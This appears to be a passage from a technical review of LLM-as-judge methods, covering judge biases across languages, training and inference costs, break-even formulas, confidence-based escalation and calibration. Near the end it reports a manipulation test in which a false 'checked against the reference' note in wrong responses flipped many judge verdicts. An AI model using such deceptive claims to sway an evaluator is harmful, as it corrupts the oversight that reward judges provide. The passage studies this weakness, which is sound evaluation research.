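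The four judges also did badly on the four adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse response looks better on the surface. They scored below 50% on every part, while GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%. Changing the instructions often made little difference. Auto-J's accuracy was 58.3% with a prompt specifically about factual errors in answers to questions, compared with 59.6% with its usual prompt.

Huang, Qu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. To support this, they trained DeBERTa, an encoder about 20 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, compared with 82.2% for a 7-billion-parameter language model also trained as a classifier. The two were also close on PandaLM's and Prometheus's test sets. DeBERTa did much worse on Auto-J's, possibly because many of the examples were too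 long for it.

The DeBERTa result shows that these test sets did not require a large language model, though the larger judges may still have learned more than DeBERTa did. The LLMBar results are also weak evidence against fine-tuning, because the researchers did not test the same models before training. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's later experiments, judges that were prompted but not fine-tuned also scored below 50% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

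Results from later judges address part of this criticism. Selene Mini, which was trained on several formats together, improved on some data from outside its training sets, though not on long answers to open questions. The judges in the shelf-life study also learned more than the answers to their training questions. On unseen questions with responses from weaker models, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 30.8% before training to 58.5% with the combined recipe. But these questions came from the same collection as the training questions and used the same format. Developers still need to test a judge on any new format or set of criteria they plan to use.

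### Languages and criteria

Nearly all the judges described so far were tested mainly or only in English. *PRIMEAPE*, published in November 2026, shows that a judge's results in English can reveal little about its performance in other languages. It contains 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better response, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The researchers gave the same task to twelve judges, none of which had special training as a judge and three of which had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

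The first problem was getting a usable verdict. The middle columns of the table show how often each of the three small judges gave a verdict that a program could read. The last two columns are averages over all twelve judges. The position score runs from −1 (the judge always picks the second response) to +1 (it always picks the first). Length bias is how many percentage points more often the judges preferred the longer response than people did.

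| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Position score | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69.0% | 52.3% | 31.3% | +0.21 | +7.5 |
| French | 95.3% | 95.3% | 99.8% | +0.09 | +3.1 |
| Hindi | 62.7% | 82.6% | 80.0% | +0.07 | −2.8 |
| Norwegian | 98.2% | 45.9% | 67.2% | +0.20 | +8.9 |
| Spanish | 96.7% | 97.7% | 83.7% | +0.20 | +8.9 |
| Urdu | 85.2% | 63.1% | 94.4% | +0.11 | +8.1 |
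| Yoruba | 12.9% | 1.9% | 55.8% | +0.08 | −0.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B gave a readable verdict less often in English than in any other language, while Phi-4-mini almost never gave one in Yoruba. The position score covers only comparisons with readable verdicts in both orders, so the low score in Yoruba is not very reassuring.

Correcting a judge's length bias based on English results could make it worse in another language. Llama-3.1-8B preferred longer responses 10.3 points more often than people did in English, but 14.7 points less often in Hindi. Subtracting a fixed length bonus from its scores to fix the English results would move the judge further from people's preferences in Hindi.

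Position and length bias also vary by criterion. Averaged over languages, the position score was +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness, while length bias was 1.4 points for relevance and 6.5 points for naturalness. Averaging over criteria can hide large errors in opposite directions. In French, judges preferred the longer response 12.6 points more often than people did on naturalness and 10.5 points less often on relevance, but the average over all five criteria was +3.1 points.

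Ties caused further errors. Annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie, but many judges still picked a winner. This is why GPT-4o-mini and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models were right only 6% of the time on safety in Yoruba. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the twelve judges that was more accurate overall than always giving the most common human label for each language and criterion.

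These differences are not due to language alone, since the researchers worded the prompts differently in French and Hindi than in the other five languages, and the English responses came from older models. Each language other than English has only 19 or 20 instructions, and a single annotator labelled each pair. The results come from prompted judges, so they don't show whether training would reduce the differences. A developer who trains a judge on English data and uses it in Hindi needs Hindi test labels for each criterion, and should first check that the judge returns a readable verdict.

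## Working out what each method costs

A developer pays for a trained judge's labels and training once, then pays a small amount for every judgment:

C = L + T + sN

L is the cost of the labels, T the cost of training, s the small judge's cost per judgment and N the number of judgments. A large judge that works from a prompt costs bN, where b is its price per judgment. Setting the two totals equal gives the break-even point:

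N₀ = (L + T) / (b − s)

If labels and training cost $100, and each judgment costs 1 cent with the large judge and 0.1 cent with the small one, the small judge becomes cheaper overall after about 11,100 judgments. If the small judge costs at least as much per judgment as the large one, it never becomes cheaper.

### Labels

Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for the 3,766 criterion labels behind their reward probe, or $0.00065 each. The price was low partly because GPT-4o checked a response against its whole rubric in one call. Each of the 500 calls cost about half a cent.

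Human labels cost far more than GPT-4o's. The experts who rated critiques of philosophical arguments took 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short one. At an assumed rate of $60 an hour, that is $5 to $15 per label, roughly 8,000 to 23,000 times GPT-4o's price. A yes-or-no verdict on a narrow criterion is quicker, but even at 30 seconds each, 3,766 of them would take 31 hours and cost about $1,900. Once an answer key or labelling program exists, each label costs almost nothing.

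### Training

The compute Liu and colleagues used to train judges on about 164,000 examples is a rough guide to what the other methods need. One epoch of supervised fine-tuning took about 10 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, or about 80 A100-hours. A hundred steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO took about 20 hours on 32 A100s, or about 640 A100-hours. Reinforcement learning needs so much compute because the judge has to write eight reasoning traces for each example before learning from them.

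Judges without reasoning did best after one or two epochs (80 to 160 A100-hours). Judges with reasoning needed two or three epochs and then 100 to 200 steps of GRPO, for a total of 800 to 1,520 A100-hours, about ten times as much.

Training a probe requires running the labelled prompts through the model once and fitting a small classifier. At the 0.08 seconds per criterion that Xie and colleagues measured, the pass over 3,766 prompts takes about five minutes.

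### Running the judge

How long a judge takes depends largely on how many tokens it writes, because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to write its output one token at a time. Liu and colleagues' best reasoning judge wrote about 980 tokens per verdict, while a probe writes none.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) timed judgments with and without written reasoning on a laptop. Qwen3.5-4B, allowed up to 4,000 tokens, took a median of 117 seconds per judgment, while a model of the same size that writes no text took 0.7 seconds. Reasoning improved accuracy substantially on JudgeBench, where the first model scored 84.0% and the second at most 69.1% without a reference answer.

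Running a reward judge can take more compute than training it. Liu and colleagues served their reasoning judge on 32 A100s for about 120 hours. That is about 3,840 A100-hours, at least two and a half times the compute used to train the judge.

### A break-even example

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, cost $0.10 and $0.50. With a 2,000-token prompt and 250 tokens of output, a judgment costs

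b = 2,000 × $0.000004 + 250 × $0.00002 = $0.013

with Opus and $0.000325 with Haiku. This is close to the $13.33 and $0.29 per 1,000 judgments that Subramanian measured on JudgeBench.

The table's costs for the small judge assume that an A100 costs $2 per hour and that all labels come from Opus at the prices above, with 980 tokens of output when the label includes a critique. We assume that one pass without written output costs $0.0001, slightly more than the going rate for Jev, a commercial model that returns verdicts without text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports paying $0.042 per million input tokens for Jev. We also assume that the reasoning judge costs as much per token as Haiku.

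| Small judge | Labels | Training | Each judgment | Break-even against Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 500 labelled responses, 7.5 criteria each | $6.50 | Under $1 | $0.0008 | About 550 judgments |
| Fine-tuned on 164,000 verdicts, one epoch | $2,132 | $160 | $0.0001 | About 178,000 |
| Fine-tuned on 164,000 critiques for two epochs, then 100 steps of GRPO | $4,526 | $1,600 | $0.0007 | About 498,000 |

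Most of the gap between the first two rows comes from the number of labels, which the developer can choose. Fine-tuning also works with far fewer labels; Zangooei and colleagues got good results with 396 to 700 per criterion. At these prices, a judge trained on 700 verdicts for three epochs would break even after fewer than 900 judgments. When the small judge replaces its teacher, the break-even point is always higher than the number of labels, because each label costs as much as one of the teacher's judgments.

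Compared with Haiku, the fine-tuned judge in the second row would need about 10 million judgments to pay off. The other two never would, because each of their judgments costs more than Haiku's. The probe makes a separate pass for every criterion, while Haiku can check the whole rubric in one call. A developer should therefore first find out whether a cheap commercial model is accurate enough.

The example also assumes that the small judge's processor is always busy. Renting one A100 at $2 an hour costs $48 a day, which would pay for about 3,700 Opus judgments. Below that daily volume, renting the A100 costs more than calling Opus.

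Discounts delay the break-even point. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait. Text that Opus has recently processed, such as a long rubric repeated in every prompt, costs a twentieth of the normal input price. New models can also be cheaper. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model that is still listed, costs 3.75 times as much per token as Opus 5.5. A small judge has to recover its cost before the next price cut and before newer responses make retraining necessary.

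Finally, the formula treats the two judges as equally accurate. If the small judge gets 5 more verdicts in every 100 wrong, its saving of $0.0129 per judgment disappears once each wrong verdict costs the developer 26 cents.

### Why faster judging barely shortened training

When Xie and colleagues used their probe as a reward judge, it needed 10.7 times less judging time than the 8-billion-parameter generative judge, but the whole training run was only 1.26 times faster. This is partly because judging calls run in parallel, so the generative judge's 24.98 hours of judging fitted into an 11.2-hour run.

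A simple model shows how much the calls overlapped. Let F be the time the run spends on everything except waiting for the judge, J the total judging time and k the average number of calls that overlap:

elapsed time = F + J/k

If F and k were the same in both runs, the reported times give k = 9.7 and F = 8.6 hours. On that assumption, the generative judge added about 2.6 hours to its run, and the probe added about a quarter of an hour to the other. The remaining 8.6 hours of each run went on generating responses, updating the policy and saving checkpoints. An instantaneous judge would have made the run with the generative judge only 1.30 times faster.

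A small judge may cut the bill by a larger or smaller percentage than it cuts the elapsed time. If the judge has its own processors, the developer pays for them throughout the run, even when they are idle, so a small judge saves money mainly by needing fewer of them.

### Why pairwise rewards cost more

A pointwise judge needs k judgments to reward a group of k responses. With a pairwise judge, Liu and colleagues rewarded each response with the share of the other responses it beat. Every response then has to meet every other one, which takes

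k(k − 1)/2

comparisons. Each of the k responses has k − 1 opponents, and the division by 2 avoids counting the same pair twice.

| Responses per group | Pointwise judgments | Pairwise comparisons | Pairwise, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |

Doubling the group from 8 to 16 responses doubles the number of pointwise judgments but more than quadruples the number of pairwise ones. Each pairwise prompt is also longer because it contains two responses. The longer prompts may explain why, with groups of eight, pairwise training took Liu and colleagues about six times as long as pointwise training, although it required only three and a half times as many judgments.

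A developer who only wants the best of k responses can run a knockout tournament, which takes k − 1 comparisons. The tournament doesn't provide the full set of rewards that GRPO needs, because most responses lose early and are compared with few others.

### A 9-billion-parameter model against Haiku

Subramanian's November 2026 study tests whether cheap models can replace large judges. It covers decision models, which answer a question such as "Is A or B better?" with a probability for each option instead of text. One family, Kev, has open weights and comes in several sizes. Its developer fine-tuned the smaller versions on classification tasks, without human preference data, so they are not specialist judges.

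| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench verdicts that change with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 71.8% | 57.3% | 38.6% |
| Kev-9B | 69.1% | 74.7% | 58.0% | 38.3% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 29.3% |
| Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 2.6% |

The accuracy figures use probabilities averaged over both orders of the responses. Guessing would score 25% on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, and 50% on the other two benchmarks.

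Kev-9B roughly matches Haiku on the two pairwise benchmarks, but its verdicts depend more on the order of the responses. Doubling the model's size barely reduced this dependence. Asking Kev-9B to check each response against a list of yes-or-no questions raised its score to 81.4% on LLMBar and 73.0% on RewardBench 2, but did not help on JudgeBench. Haiku writes the questions specific to each prompt, which made the method with the smaller Kev-4B about as expensive as using Haiku as the judge.

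Asking for a simple verdict also saves only a modest amount. At Jev's price per token, 1,000 Kev-4B verdicts cost $0.04 to $0.09, compared with $0.07 to $0.29 for Haiku.

### Sending doubtful cases to a larger judge

In escalation, a small judge evaluates every case first, and a larger model judges again whenever the small judge's confidence is below a threshold. In the coat question, for example, the small judge's verdict stands if it gives B a probability of 0.97, but the pair goes to the larger model if that probability is only 0.6.

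With a share x of cases escalated, the average cost per judgment is s + xb, and the break-even point becomes

N₀ = (L + T) / ((1 − x)b − s)

For the judge fine-tuned on verdicts in the earlier table, escalating half the cases doubles the break-even point to about 358,000 judgments.

If prompts were escalated at random, accuracy would rise in a straight line from the small judge's level to the large one's as more were escalated. Escalation by confidence is worthwhile only if it beats that line. Subramanian tested this with Opus 5.5 as the larger judge. He chose each threshold on 30% of the prompts, aiming to stay within a point of Opus, and evaluated it on the rest. The first judges were Kev-4B, Jev (whose size is not public) and pplx-decider, a 27-billion-parameter model from Perplexity. Kev-9B was not among them.

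| First judge and benchmark | First judge alone | Share sent to Opus | Accuracy with escalation | Same share sent at random | Opus alone | Cost relative to Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, JudgeBench | 65.3% | 67% | 89.5% | 84.9% | 94.4% | 70% |
| Jev, JudgeBench | 81.5% | 60% | 92.3% | 89.2% | 94.4% | 62% |
| pplx-decider, JudgeBench | 81.5% | 41% | 91.5% | 86.7% | 94.4% | 43% |
| Kev-4B, LLMBar | 78.2% | 80% | 91.0% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 83% |
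| Jev, LLMBar | 87.5% | 10% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 91.7% | 15% |
| pplx-decider, LLMBar | 90.0% | 17% | 91.7% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 21% |

Escalation saved the most money when the first judge was already good. Kev-4B, the only small judge known to have fewer than 15 billion parameters, had to escalate most of its cases and saved only 17% to 30%. This was partly because Subramanian escalated every pair on which Kev-4B's verdict changed when the responses swapped places, which happened on more than a third of the JudgeBench pairs.

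Li, Miao and colleagues found larger savings on easier material. They used an earlier version of Jev as the first judge and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the second. On 1,610 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, the combination sent 31% of them to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, for 41% of the fee. On two new sets of pairs where correctness was hard to check, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent 74% of them to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee.

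### The calibration that escalation requires

Escalation depends mainly on the judge being less confident when it is wrong. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones perfectly. Across five benchmarks, Jev scored 0.71 to 0.88 and Kev-4B 0.63 to 0.81.

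A judge can rank its verdicts well even if its probabilities are all too high, and a threshold chosen on labelled examples corrects for that. The probabilities themselves have to be accurate if the developer wants to set the threshold from costs. Suppose a wrong verdict costs e, the large judge is right with probability r on such cases, and the small judge's confidence is q. Escalation is then worthwhile when the expected reduction in errors exceeds the price of the call:

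(r − q)e > b

Suppose Opus is right with probability r = 0.9, a wrong verdict costs $1 and a call to Opus costs $0.013. The developer should then escalate a case whenever q, the small judge's probability of being right, is below 0.887. If the small judge reports a q of 0.95 but is right only 80% of the time, it will keep cases it should escalate, at an average loss of 8.7 cents each.

A larger judge is not necessarily better calibrated. Kev-9B's expected calibration error was 0.098, worse than Kev-4B's 0.058, while Jev's was 0.019. A correction fitted on one kind of material also may not suit another. Li, Miao and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which makes all of a judge's probabilities more or less extreme by one fitted amount. The best setting on their small RewardBench sample would raise a verdict's probability from 0.9 to 0.97, while the best setting on JudgeBench would lower it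 to 0.74. On new examples, the corrections made the probabilities worse on RewardBench and JudgeBench and better only on HaluEval, a test of factual accuracy.

The threshold therefore needs labels from the developer's own material. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold that looked best left a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Li, Miao and colleagues cut the risk to about 5% by allowing for sampling error and choosing a threshold that still looked safe at the lower end of its confidence interval. Subramanian didn't allow for sampling error, and on RewardBench 2 the 78 prompts used to set the threshold happened to be easier than the rest. Jev escalated nothing on that benchmark and finished 8.5 points below Opus.

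No confidence threshold can catch the mistakes that a judge makes confidently. Among Jev's verdicts on RM-Bench with a confidence of at least 0.9, 1.5% were wrong when the better response was the more elaborate one, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse response was, as in the coat question. A deceptive response can exploit the same weakness. When Subramanian added a note to wrong responses claiming that someone had checked them against the reference solution, Kev-9B reversed 36% of its correct pairwise verdicts and Haiku reversed 2.3%. He did not measure how many of the reversed verdicts were confident enough to avoid escalation.

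### Sharing one reference answer

When many responses address the same question, the large model can answer it once and give the small judge that answer as a reference, instead of judging the doubtful responses itself.

Subramanian compared judging methods on 180 questions, each with a single correct answer and 16 responses. GPT-5.6 wrote one reference answer per question, and Kev-4B used it to pick one of the responses. The pick was correct 87.2% of the time, compared with 65.0% when Kev-4B had a checklist and no reference. GPT-5.6 scored 91.2% when it reasoned about all 16 responses itself, but that cost $0.0827 per question, about 17 times the $0.0049 for the reference and Kev-4B together.

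The saving depends on using the same reference for several judgments. On JudgeBench, where Subramanian counted one reference for every judgment, the method cost $4.47 per 1,000 judgments and was about 5 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 judging directly, which cost $6.76. The method also needs questions with one checkable answer. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instruction following, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.
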